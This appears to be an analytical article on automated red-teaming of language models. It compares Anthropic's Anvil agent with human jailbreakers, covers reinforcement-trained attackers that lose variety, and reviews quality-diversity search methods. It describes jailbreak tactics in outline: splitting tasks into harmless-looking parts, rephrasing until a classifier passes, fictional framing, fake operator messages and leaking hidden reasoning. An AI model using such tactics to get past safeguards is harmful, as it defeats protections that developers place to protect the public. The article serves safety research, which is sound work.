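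Anvil's six exclusive strategies suggest that it also found some approaches that were new relative to the human sample. They scored well, but a median of six values could change a lot with one or two more strategies. The humans found 18 exclusive strategies, and a developer who had replaced the bounty with Anvil might have seen none of them.

The low median score of those 18 strategies may understate the loss. A strategy's score depends on both the idea and how well the attacker carries it out, and Anvil usually got better results than people from strategies both used, so some of the human-only strategies might score much higher if Anvil used them. Anthropic could check by giving Anvil those 18 strategies as starting suggestions. If they led to severe jailbreaks, that would show Anvil had been missing important ideas.

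The contest also compared Anvil, whose sessions all ran on Claude, with hundreds of bounty participants who had different backgrounds and habits. A single human expert would probably have used far fewer than 48 strategies, so the count is good evidence that a varied crowd searches more widely than Anvil, but weak evidence that a typical person does.

### Estimating what both sides missed

The overlap between the two sides' strategies also gives a rough estimate of how many strategies neither side used. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

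Here, Anvil's 36 strategies are one catch and the 48 human strategies are the other. People found 30 of Anvil's 36, or 83%. If they also found 83% of all the strategies that exist, the total is

36 × 48 / 30 ≈ 58.

The two sides found 54 between them, which leaves about four unseen. Multiplying together the numbers that each side alone found, then dividing by the number both found, gives the same estimate directly: 18 × 6 / 30 = 3.6.

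This calculation assumes that the two searches were independent, meaning that people were no more likely to find a strategy Anvil had found than one it had missed. That is unlikely, because bounty participants read published jailbreak research and Claude has probably learned from much of the same material. Some strategies are also easy for anyone to think of. Both effects increase the overlap, so the calculation underestimates the total.

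If some of the 30 shared strategies came from published work and both sides were certain to try them, those strategies are not evidence of how well either side finds unpublished ones. An estimate of how many strategies neither side found should therefore leave them out of the overlap.

| Shared strategies that both sides took from published work | Estimated number unseen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
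| 0 of 30 | 4 | 58 |
| 20 of 30 | 11 | 65 |
| 27 of 30 | 36 | 90 |

The estimate of four is probably low, because the method can't count strategies that both sides had almost no chance of finding. It would be too high if the two sides had opposite strengths, since each would then tend to miss what the other found and the overlap would be unusually small. That seems less likely, given that both sides found 30 of the 54 strategies.

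### How sampling and grouping affect the split

Because the researchers compared samples, a "human-only" strategy may be one that Anvil used in a session outside the sample, and vice versa. Suppose each sample has a 90% chance of including any strategy that its side used. Then only 81% of the strategies that both sides used would appear in both samples. The 30 strategies found in both samples would imply about 37 that both sides used, and about three of the missing seven would look exclusive to each side. Those three would be half of Anvil's six exclusive strategies, but only a sixth of the human side's 18.

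This kind of sampling changes the split but needn't distort the estimated total, because it reduces the product of the two catches and their overlap by the same proportion. Some of the "unseen" strategies would then be ones an attacker had used but the samples missed.

Grouping errors can distort both the overlap and the estimated total. Claude may have put two different ideas under one description, such as two unrelated ways of using a foreign language. If five of the 30 shared groups each combined a human idea with a different Anvil idea, the true overlap would be 25 and the estimated total would rise to 69, with about ten strategies unseen. If Claude instead split one idea into separate human and Anvil groups because the wording differed, the true overlap would be larger and the estimated total lower.

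Claude was also grouping attacks written partly by Claude. It might draw finer distinctions between attacks in a style similar to its own, or it might treat that style itself as a strategy, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Human experts could check for bias by grouping a sample of the attacks without knowing which side wrote them.

Even a perfect grouping would count strategies, not weaknesses in the target. To compare weaknesses, Anthropic would have to repair the classifier against one side's strategies and then test which of the other side's strategies still worked.

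### Faster leaks of similar severity

Anvil's results on hidden reasoning are a clearer case of finding the same failures faster. Some Claude models work through a problem in text that Anthropic hides from users. Attackers tried to make protected models reveal this text while solving maths, science and programming tasks. A leak counted as serious if it was complete enough to pass a set threshold.

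智东西 reports that Anvil found its first serious leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. By about 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. But the worst leaks Anvil found were about as severe as the worst the experts found. Anthropic describes Anvil's main advantages as efficiency and the number of tasks it could cover.

The ratio of 235 between the two request counts is very uncertain because it is based on one first success per side, and luck strongly affects when that comes. If every request had a fixed, independent chance of causing a serious leak, the 95% confidence interval for the true advantage would run from about 6 to about 9,000 times. The 38 tasks are stronger evidence that Anvil was faster, since they don't depend on a single lucky attempt.

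The human experts also seem to have used a good deal of automation, so the contest was probably between an AI agent and people running scripts. The experts took a little over 27 hours to find their first serious leak. If they sent the 102,200 requests in that time, they averaged about one per second, which nobody could do by typing.

Anvil's faster search, which used about 132,000 requests to the experts' total of about 2.04 million, did not find a worse leak. No published count compares the two sides' strategies on this task, so they may have found different weaknesses even though their leaks were similarly severe.

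Anthropic then used Anvil to test improvements to the classifiers. 智东西 gives results for two types of test. In one, researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks, and the share that got past the classifiers fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In the other, Anvil could adapt to the new defences, and the number of requests it needed before half its sessions produced a serious leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.

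The improvements stopped almost all the recorded attacks but made Anvil only about three times slower. The classifiers may have learned to recognise particular attacks while keeping the underlying weakness, so that Anvil only had to find new versions. Or the improvements may have removed some weaknesses, and Anvil may have found others. Both explanations fit the figures, but only the second would mean that Anvil had found new kinds of failure.

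The improvements seem to have helped against real attackers too. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other changes to its defences in the same period, so the drop can't all be attributed to Anvil.

### Hacking tasks and the meaning of a win

In a third contest, attackers had to get protected models to carry out simulated cyberattacks. Six tasks and four versions of the target made 24 pairings. Outside experts attempted 22 of these and reported success in 11. According to 智东西, Anthropic found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Anthropic's rules required the protected model to do every step, so only two successes remained. Anvil succeeded in all 24 pairings, taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours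 to reach its first success in each.

The rule makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards hold. But a real attacker could combine a protected model with an unprotected one, and the nine excluded cases suggest that people readily do so. These cases may also show that a protected model can contribute to an attack without triggering its classifier. If the contest had allowed such combinations, the humans would have had 11 successes in 22 attempts, still well behind Anvil, but the results would have included a possible weakness that Anthropic's scoring leaves out.

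The experts might also have succeeded more often with time for more attempts. Anvil usually needed between 1,000 and 10,000 messages to complete a task with safeguards on, compared with 100 to 1,000 with them off. Two expert teams sent just over 42,000 requests during more than 225 hours of cybersecurity testing. If that total covers this contest, they averaged fewer than about 2,000 requests per pairing, near the bottom of Anvil's range with safeguards on.

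Anvil won these contests mainly with two strategies. It divided tasks into harmless-looking parts, and it rephrased requests until the classifier let them through. More than 84% of its sessions contained at least five attempts in a row to find wording that would pass. Its success across many different tasks shows that it is reliable, but those tasks may all have exposed the same few weaknesses.

### A better system and a stronger model

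Anthropic also compared Anvil with its best earlier automated system, which could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again but had no tools for checking the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the earlier system completed 75, 智东西 reports.

Anvil failed only six tasks, so it must have completed at least 69 of the 75 that the earlier system completed. It also completed between 43 and 49 that the earlier system did not. Anthropic therefore lost at most six of these tasks by replacing the earlier system and gained at least 43, but it could have lost up to 18 strategies by replacing people with Anvil in the biology contest.

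The 43 to 49 extra tasks may reflect greater speed rather than new kinds of failures. The classifier's scores let Anvil build on partial progress, as the fuzzer did in the "bad!" example, so the earlier system might have completed many of the same tasks with a larger budget. If the human testers couldn't see the scores, that could also explain some of Anvil's advantage over them.

Anthropic found that Anvil generally broke a larger share of its targets when it ran on a more capable Claude model. Panfilov and colleagues found a similar trend, but neither result shows whether stronger models used different strategies. Anthropic could test this by running Anvil on a weaker and a stronger Claude model, giving the weaker one a much larger budget, and sorting both sets of attacks by strategy together with the human ones. If the stronger model used some of the 18 strategies that only humans had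 used, and the weaker one still did not, the extra capability would have widened the range of strategies as well as speeding up the search.

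## What happens to variety when an attacker is trained to win

Anthropic made Anvil stronger by running it on more capable models. Developers can also train an attacker directly, usually with reinforcement learning. If the attacker is rewarded only for breaking the target, then once it has found one way to do that, it gains nothing by looking for another.

### How an attacker learns from success

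Many recent studies use a method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attacks that share a goal. In Tava's experiment, whose diversity measure appears earlier, each round of learning had five steps:

1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests.
2. The target replies to every attack, and a judge gives each reply a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.
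3. For each request, a program compares every attack's mark with the average of the 16.
4. The program adjusts the attacker so that the wording of above-average attacks becomes more likely and the wording of below-average attacks becomes less likely.
5. The adjusted attacker writes a new batch.

The comparison in the third step produces a score called the advantage:

advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks.

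If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Four copies of one attack score the same as four different attacks. If all 16 succeed, every score is zero, so the attacker learns nothing more from that request, even if it has written the same attack 16 times.

### Two strategies that work equally well

Training can favour one strategy over another even when both work equally well. Suppose an attacker uses strategy A in 30% of its attempts and strategy B in 20%. Both always succeed, and the other 50% of attempts fail. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.5, so a success with either strategy is 0.5 above average.

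Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner in which the balance between two strategies changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B,

where p is how often the attacker uses a strategy and a is how far its reward exceeds the average. Here A gets a push of 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and B gets 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. A gains on B only because the attacker already used it more, and the gain makes A's next push larger still. Following the equations forward gives these shares:

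| Attempts that still fail | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 62% | 28% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% |

The narrowing slows as the attacker fails less often, because a success is then barely better than the average attempt. A short training run might therefore end with B still in use. If A also worked more often than B, it would replace B faster.

A real attacker model writes word by word rather than picking a whole strategy at once, and its training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Sinha and colleagues argue that such penalties only work against the narrowing and need careful tuning. They instead divide each reward by how common the outcome is, so a success with B would count 1.5 times as much as one with A. On a simple grid task with four equally good answers, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version found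 all four. They did not test the correction on red-teaming, which would first require deciding which attacks use the same strategy.

Training doesn't reinforce a strategy that the attacker never tries. A strategy it uses once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 14% chance of appearing in a batch of 1,536 attacks. Early training therefore mostly strengthens what the attacker already does fairly often.

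### Early rewards for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to fix this by paying the attacker for novelty. Their total reward was roughly

toxicity of the reply − drift from the original model + randomness + new wording + new meaning,

with a weight on each term after the first. The wording term compared the words of each attack with those of every earlier attack, and the meaning term compared their embeddings. Repeating an attack therefore became less and less profitable.

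The attacker was a small version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. When rewarded for novelty, it produced much more varied attacks than an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against all three targets. It was equally successful against one target and more successful against the other two. Making its word choices more random helped much less than rewarding novelty. But the researchers measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, which they had also used to reward novelty, so the greater variety doesn't show that the attacker found more weaknesses.

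The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier labeled toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had produced no toxic replies in its developer's tests. Some of these may be classifier errors. In one published example, Llama 2 politely said that a language model could not become a doctor, and the classifier gave the reply a 94% chance of being toxic. Other replies were stranger, such as a claim that children cannot support their parents in any way. Few human red-teamers would have looked for that, so the novelty reward may have exposed an unusual failure.

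Novelty rewards have to be balanced against attack success, and Hong and colleagues warn that the right weights may differ between models. *DiveR-CT* (2024) found that rewards based on past attacks can encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

OpenAI researchers took a different approach. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated choosing a goal from achieving it. A language model first wrote a long list of goals, each with a test for success, and the attacker then learned to achieve whichever goal it was given. Its reward was

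success × similarity to an example for that goal × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The terms are multiplied, so an attack that does badly on any of them earns little reward. The similarity term ties attacks to the varied list of goals. The difference term applies when the attacker makes several attempts at one goal. In one version, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so the attacker could earn this reward only by changing its style or tactics.

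Each type of attacker was trained three times against GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, a diversity of 0 means all the attacks have the same embedding.

| Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded mainly for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
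| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for changing style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Separating the goals recovered much of the lost variety and lowered success only modestly, though every trained attacker was still less varied than the untrained one. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best attempt in each series, the attacker rewarded mainly for success and those trained to make several attempts all reached 100% success, so a test that allowed several tries would have hidden the difference.

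The separate goals mattered less than the design suggests. A general filter for harmful content determined the success rates, and the attackers learned to trigger it while largely ignoring their assigned goals. Only 15% of attacks from the one-attempt version achieved their assigned goal, as did 3% of attacks from the versions that made several attempts. The method worked better for prompt injection, where an attack succeeded only if it achieved its assigned goal. Training raised success from 2% to 32–42%, but diversity of style still fell from 0.78 to 0.50–0.62.

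### New wording, same strategy

An attacker can satisfy a diversity reward by rephrasing the same idea. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4.1 and found that it almost always presented harmful requests as research for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two ways of keeping its word choices unpredictable. One rewarded unpredictable openings, and the other rebalanced the training to keep unpredictability steady.

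The bonus raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. The rebalancing changed neither figure much. The researchers read the attacks and found that the bonus had led the attacker to use documentaries, training courses and consultants as well as novels. They considered these changes superficial because every attack still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

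A target trained on narrow attacks can also remain vulnerable to other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a target together. The target then failed on only 4.7% of requests in a standard test, but on 24% of a collection of published jailbreaks in a different style. That was down from 39.3% before training, so training against even a narrow attacker helped. The researchers suggest that the remaining weakness may come from the lack of variety in the training attacks, but they did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

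Two later methods reward new strategies instead of new wording. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that the attackers it studied could earn diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unseen published attacks stopped improving during training. Its own attacker is rewarded for using strategies that differ from those on a list of known ones, which the researchers update during training. If the list were fixed, the attacker could keep earning the reward by repeating one strategy that was not on it.

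*CoFiBreak* (2026) uses a language model to sort attacks into a fixed list of strategies and rewards the attacker for covering more of them. The attacker succeeded on 98.8% of requests in a standard test within ten attempts, and against several leading models it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best rival method. This is good evidence that a trained attacker can be both successful and varied. But strategies missing from the list don't count, so the result shows better coverage of known strategies without showing that the attacker can discover new ones.

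Padmakumar and colleagues had mixed results when they added a diversity term to their general-purpose attacker. They collected attacks from the model before training, then rewarded it during training for writing attacks unlike those. In one configuration, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on goals it had trained on, but more often on goals it had not seen. Its successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained model's.

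Adding the diversity term made training fail under the settings that had worked best without it, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on goals it had practised. The researchers could not explain why. They had weighted success and diversity equally and lacked the computing power to try other weightings. The reward also had a loophole that let an attacker score well by repeating a single attack, as long as the untrained model would not have written it.

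Training for longer can also make an attacker too specialised. Padmakumar and colleagues got the best results on the goals used in training after three passes through the data, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. In preliminary experiments, attackers trained on only one goal wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited flaws in the automatic judge.

### Targets that differ or fight back

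Training an attacker against varied targets can discourage repetition, even without a reward for novelty. In preliminary runs for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single target, and it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding targets reduced the problem, especially when they resisted different kinds of attack, because no single strategy then worked against all of them.

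The early version of GPT-Red that attacked nine models had trained against all of them, and they did not change during its training. Its attacks on one model did not always work on the others, so it had learned to adapt to particular models. It may still have used only one or two strategies against each, in which case a developer testing a single model would see little of the variety across models.

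Targets that keep learning also force an attacker to change. When GPT-Red's developers trained attacker and target together, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Simple attacks, such as fake messages from the system's operator, appeared early in training, while more complex ones, such as text imitating the target's own reasoning, appeared only later. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, old or new, so they had not just swapped one narrow skill for another.

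By contrast, attackers trained against a fixed target did well against that target but worse against others, and were more likely to suffer mode collapse.

Complex strategies appeared late in training, which suggests that training can help an attacker find strategies it couldn't find before. But an early version might have found the same strategies given far more attempts, and Wallace and colleagues do not report testing this. They say that the finished GPT-Red shows "strong diversity" across repeated attempts in the same setting, but they base this on "qualitative inspection" and do not count the strategies.

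In a small experiment reported in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava trained one attacker against a target that also learned and another against a frozen target. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the learning target had kept 89% of its original diversity, while the other had kept 50%. The first attacker also lost diversity with more training, so the changing target delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

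Each kind had only one run, so chance may have exaggerated the gap. In Tava's earlier study, all three attackers that faced a learning target fell below 75% at least once by the twelfth update.

The follow-up also helps explain where the narrowing starts. Attacks that resembled the previous batch's successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled its failures, even when the target was frozen. Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general from the first batch. Some approaches worked better from the start, and rewarding success encouraged the attacker to concentrate on them. Tava could not separate this effect from the feedback in Sinha and colleagues' model, because that would require changing the reward.

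### A test of falling diversity

In an earlier study, from November 2026, Tava tried to reproduce the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both open-weight models. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and in each round the attacker updated twice and the target once.

Tava set its criterion for loss of diversity in advance. The measure had to fall below 0.75, with its whole 95% confidence interval also below that value. The attacker also had to remain effective, which included raising its first-attempt success by at least 10 percentage points. No run met the criterion after four or eight rounds, but all three did after twelve.

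Diversity sometimes rose before it fell. One attacker's diversity reached 1.41 times its original level after a single update, and another's reached 1.66 times after two. A little training may lead an attacker to try attacks it would otherwise avoid, before more training narrows it to the ones that work.

The result is weaker than "three out of three" suggests. Tava decided to stop, partly to save money, after seeing that all three runs had recently fallen below the threshold. Once adjusted for attack length, every confidence interval extended above 0.75, so no run would have met the criterion. All three adjusted intervals were still below 1, which is good evidence that diversity fell, but not that it fell by at least a quarter.

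The three attackers also ended up with different mixes of tactics. Hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in the final batch of one run, 63% in another and 32% in the third. A developer might therefore recover some variety by training several attackers separately and using them all.

### Fewer strategies by share, more successes by count

An attacker can still have a strategy whose share has fallen. The table converts Tava's percentages into approximate numbers of successful attacks. Each column covers 13,824 attempts, from the first or last three batches of all three runs.

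| Automatic strategy label | Successes in first batches | Successes in last batches |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 78 | 3,549 |
| Change of format | 288 | 882 |
| Overriding instructions | 91 | 432 |
| Misleading context | 56 | 623 |
| Role play | 21 | 124 |
| Disguised wording | 3 | 6 |
| Claims of authority | 4 | 2 or fewer |

The share of successes that used a change of format fell from 53% to 16%, but the trained attackers succeeded with it about three times as often, even though the targets had been learning to resist. Five of the seven strategies produced far more successes after training, and only claims of authority produced fewer. Because the labels cover broad strategies, the counts could miss a loss of variety within each one. On this evidence, training made the attackers more repetitive but did not much reduce the range of strategies that worked for them.

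Training an attacker only to succeed tends to narrow the range of its attacks, particularly over a long run against one unchanging target. Varied targets and rewards for new strategies can reduce this narrowing, but rewards for new wording may only make the attacks look more varied. Strategies that were rare to begin with are the most likely to disappear, because a few failed attempts can be enough for training to eliminate them. A developer can guard against this loss with little extra work by saving copies of the attacker from early in training and running them alongside the final version.

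## Search methods that reward difference

Some search methods preserve variety at every step. They keep an attempt that differs from earlier ones, even if it works badly, because it might lead to something better. These methods come from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly copies promising solutions and makes small random changes to them.

### Novelty search in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested this idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The maze had dead ends that led close to the goal. If robots were rewarded for finishing close to the goal, which is the obvious way to evolve such a network, a robot stuck in one of these dead ends would score better than one that set off along the real route.

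Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing where few others have. Its score is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k,

where each d is the squared distance between the robot's final position and that of another robot. The comparison includes an archive of earlier robots that scored well for novelty, which discourages the search from going back over old ground. Once robots have filled the dead ends, they can earn a high score only by going somewhere else.

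| What the search rewarded | Medium maze, runs that succeeded | Hard maze, runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search's only advantage was speed. It needed 18,274 robot trials on average, while searching for the goal needed 56,334. On the hard maze, searching for the goal worked no better than random selection.

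Longer runs would probably not have helped, because progress had levelled off well before the limit of 250,000 trials. Restarting would have helped eventually, but with three successes in 40 runs, a researcher could expect about 12 failed runs, or roughly 3 million trials, before a success. Novelty search needed about 40,000 trials, including those in its one failed run, so it was about 75 times faster. Stopping stalled runs sooner would narrow the gap.

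Novelty search can also keep finding new outcomes without getting closer to a useful one. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from a maze, robots could wander into empty space and always finish somewhere new. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and searching directly for the goal succeeded in 2. An attacker that earns novelty rewards by rewording one idea has a similar problem.

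The researchers also tried treating all robots that finished in the same square of a grid as identical. With only 16 squares, novelty search took about three times as long but still solved the hard maze reliably. When they grouped robots by distance from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That grouping could put a robot in a dead end together with one on the right route. Crude categories can therefore still help a search, as long as they separate partial successes that lead to different places.

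### MAP-Elites and a small grid

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, reward quality as well as difference. An ordinary search for a fast robot returns the fastest one it finds. Their method, MAP-Elites, returns the fastest robot it finds for each combination of height and weight. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a measure of quality, such as speed, and some descriptors, such as height and weight.
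2. The user divides each descriptor into ranges, which produces a grid of cells.
3. The program generates random solutions, puts each in the cell that matches its descriptors, and keeps the best one in each cell.
4. It picks one of these solutions at random and makes a slightly changed copy.
5. It measures the copy's quality and descriptors. If the matching cell is empty or holds something worse, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.
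6. It repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

Solutions compete only within their own cell, so a slow, heavy robot survives even if light robots are much faster. In a preliminary experiment with pattern-recognising networks, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than a conventional evolutionary search. It also found better individual networks, although the conventional search was designed only to find the best one. The ancestors of good networks often came from distant parts of the grid.

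Methods like this are called quality-diversity search. Researchers commonly report two measures:

coverage = occupied cells / all cells

QD-score = sum of the quality of the best solution in each occupied cell.

Mouret and Clune's version of coverage leaves out cells that no solution could fill, such as a physically impossible combination of height and weight. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an empty cell is impossible to fill or just undiscovered.

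Suppose a red-teamer uses two risk categories (fraud and hacking) and three attack styles (role play, slang and hypotheticals), and scores each attack from 0 to 1. The search starts with two attacks, one for fraud using role play (score 0.7) and one for hacking using slang (score 0.2).

| Step | Attack copied | New attack and score | Result | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 2 of 6 | 0.9 |
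| 1 | Fraud, role play | Hacking, role play: 0.5 | Fills an empty cell | 3 of 6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Hacking, role play | Hacking, slang: 0.6 | Replaces the 0.2 attack | 3 of 6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Hacking, slang | Fraud, role play: 0.65 | Discarded, since 0.7 is better | 3 of 6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Fraud, role play | Fraud, hypotheticals: 0.1 | Fills an empty cell | 4 of 6 | 1.9 |

A search that kept only its best attack would still have just the original 0.7 attack. It would have discarded the 0.5 attack from the first step, which led to the 0.6 attack in the second. In the last step, coverage rises from 50% to 67% even though the new attack barely works, so coverage alone is a poor measure of how many attacks succeed.

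### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to language models. Its grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. In each round, the program chose a cell to improve, favouring those with weak attacks. The attacker, Llama 2 70B, rewrote an attack from elsewhere in the grid to fit the chosen cell's category and then its style. The program discarded rewrites too similar to the original. A new attack replaced the cell's current one if a judge found that it drew a more harmful reply from the target.

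After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against two less robust models. The method did better than two simpler versions, one that wrote every attack from scratch and one that rewrote attacks only within their own cells. Some of the method's success therefore came from adapting attacks that had worked in other cells.

But attacks that succeed in 92 cells do not necessarily expose 92 different weaknesses. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off the similarity filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the attacks became much more alike because the search reused the most effective ones in many cells. A cell's label can also be wrong. MAP-Elites measures each solution to decide which cell it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming files each attack under the type the attacker was asked to write, without checking that it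 fits. An attack in a "slang" cell might succeed for a reason unrelated to slang.

The researchers also ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B Chat and trained the model to refuse the attacks from 12 of the runs. The success rate of attacks from the other three runs fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model had a 39% success rate. The training attacks came from all 100 cells, so the drop doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the grid contained. Training on half the cells and testing on the other half would be more informative.

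### Better search or a stronger attacker

Samvelyan and colleagues also used a standard set of 100 harmful requests to compare Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, an earlier method that refines attacks on one request at a time. This comparison partly separates the effect of the search method from that of the attacker.

| Search method | Attacker | Requests broken, benchmark's judge | Requests broken, Llama Guard as judge |
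|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mixtral | 4 | not reported |
| PAIR | Llama 2 70B | 1 | 11 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 70B | 7 | 41 |

With the same attacker, changing the search method raised the number of broken requests from 1 to 7 by one judge's count and from 11 to 41 by the other's. Changing the attacker while keeping PAIR changed the number by only three. However, the Mixtral figure comes from an earlier study, and counts this small could easily change in a repeat.

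Some of Rainbow Teaming's gain may also have come from extra attempts. PAIR generated 2,000 prompts and Rainbow Teaming 1,000, but Rainbow Teaming selected its 1,000 from a longer search that tested 64 candidates per round. If the search ran for the usual 2,000 rounds, it tested up to 128,000 candidates.

Several later methods build on Rainbow Teaming. *RainbowPlus* (2025) reports higher success rates and greater efficiency than existing methods. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the grid to train four attackers that specialise in different styles. Its method, QDRT, rewards an attack only to the extent that it both works and fits its assigned cell. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. These are the results against Llama 3.1 8B, with the last column calculated from the other two.

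| Search method | Coverage | QD-score (maximum 154) | Average quality per occupied cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory of successful attacks | 58% | 45.5 | 0.51 |
| Training for success only | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNets, training that samples attacks in proportion to their reward | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

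The last three methods all trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the differences among them come from the training method. Their average quality per occupied cell hardly differs, so QDRT's higher total came from filling more cells. Training only for success raised the QD-score from 52.2 to 64.2 by improving quality per cell, while coverage barely changed, from 60% to 58%.

QDRT had an advantage in this comparison because its developers trained it on the same grid they used for scoring. When another model relabelled the styles, QDRT still had the highest QD-score, but a different list of styles might have given a different result. The grid is also nearly full for this target, so a much stronger attacker could add at most four percentage points of coverage, however many new weaknesses it found.

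Changing the attacker's instructions can also increase variety. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), the attacker writes from the viewpoint of an invented person, such as a political strategist. Successful attacks from the existing search method mostly relied on historical scenarios. Adding expert red-teamer personas to that method raised the success rate and widened the range of strategies among successful attacks. Ordinary-user personas, tested without the existing method, made attacks more varied but less successful than the baseline.

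None of these studies tests a weak and a strong attacker with both ordinary and diversity-seeking search on equal budgets. That experiment would show whether a better search method can make up for a weaker attacker, or whether finding some failures requires both a better method and a stronger attacker.

### What a fixed grid leaves out

A red-teamer can fill every cell of a grid and still miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to list. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance. QDRT's style judge must pick one of 11 styles, so if an attacker found a new strategy, the judge would give it one of the existing labels. The program might then discard it because the cell already held a more effective attack.

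A grid might still lead the search to unlisted failures. Novelty search solved the maze using only 16 squares because even crude categories kept a varied set of starting points. An attack grid could do the same, but someone would have to read the attacks to notice that one was new.

Another response is to take the categories from data. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected 16,854 messages in which real users had tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They identified 35 tactics by hand, used GPT-4 to look for more, and clustered the results into 5,688 distinct tactics. Some, such as hiding harm in humour, had not been systematically documented before.

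By comparison, 400 attacks written by PAIR contained 162 tactics. That is more tactics per attack than the user messages had per message, but new tactics turn up less often as a sample grows, so a fair comparison would count the tactics in 400 user messages. The large total from user messages doesn't by itself show that users were more inventive than PAIR.

Jiang and colleagues then had an attacker combine randomly chosen tactics, a method they called WildTeaming. Against the open model Vicuna 7B, WildTeaming succeeded on 93.1% of requests and PAIR on 94.3%. They also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five different successful attacks on a request within 30 tries, and averaged the five rates. WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%. AutoDAN, which optimises attacks with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on 89.3% of requests but scored only 19.4% because it could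 not find a second distinct attack.

Choosing the tactics more cleverly helps further, but mostly in finding known failures. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a system from Capital One that learns which combinations of WildTeaming's requests and tactics are likely to work. In tests of 10,000 attempts, it more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate and succeeded with a wider range of requests. But its successful attacks fell into categories that the WildTeaming researchers had already documented, as one would expect from a system that only recombines existing requests and tactics.

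An open-ended archive like the one in novelty search needs no list of categories, but someone still has to decide how to measure distance.

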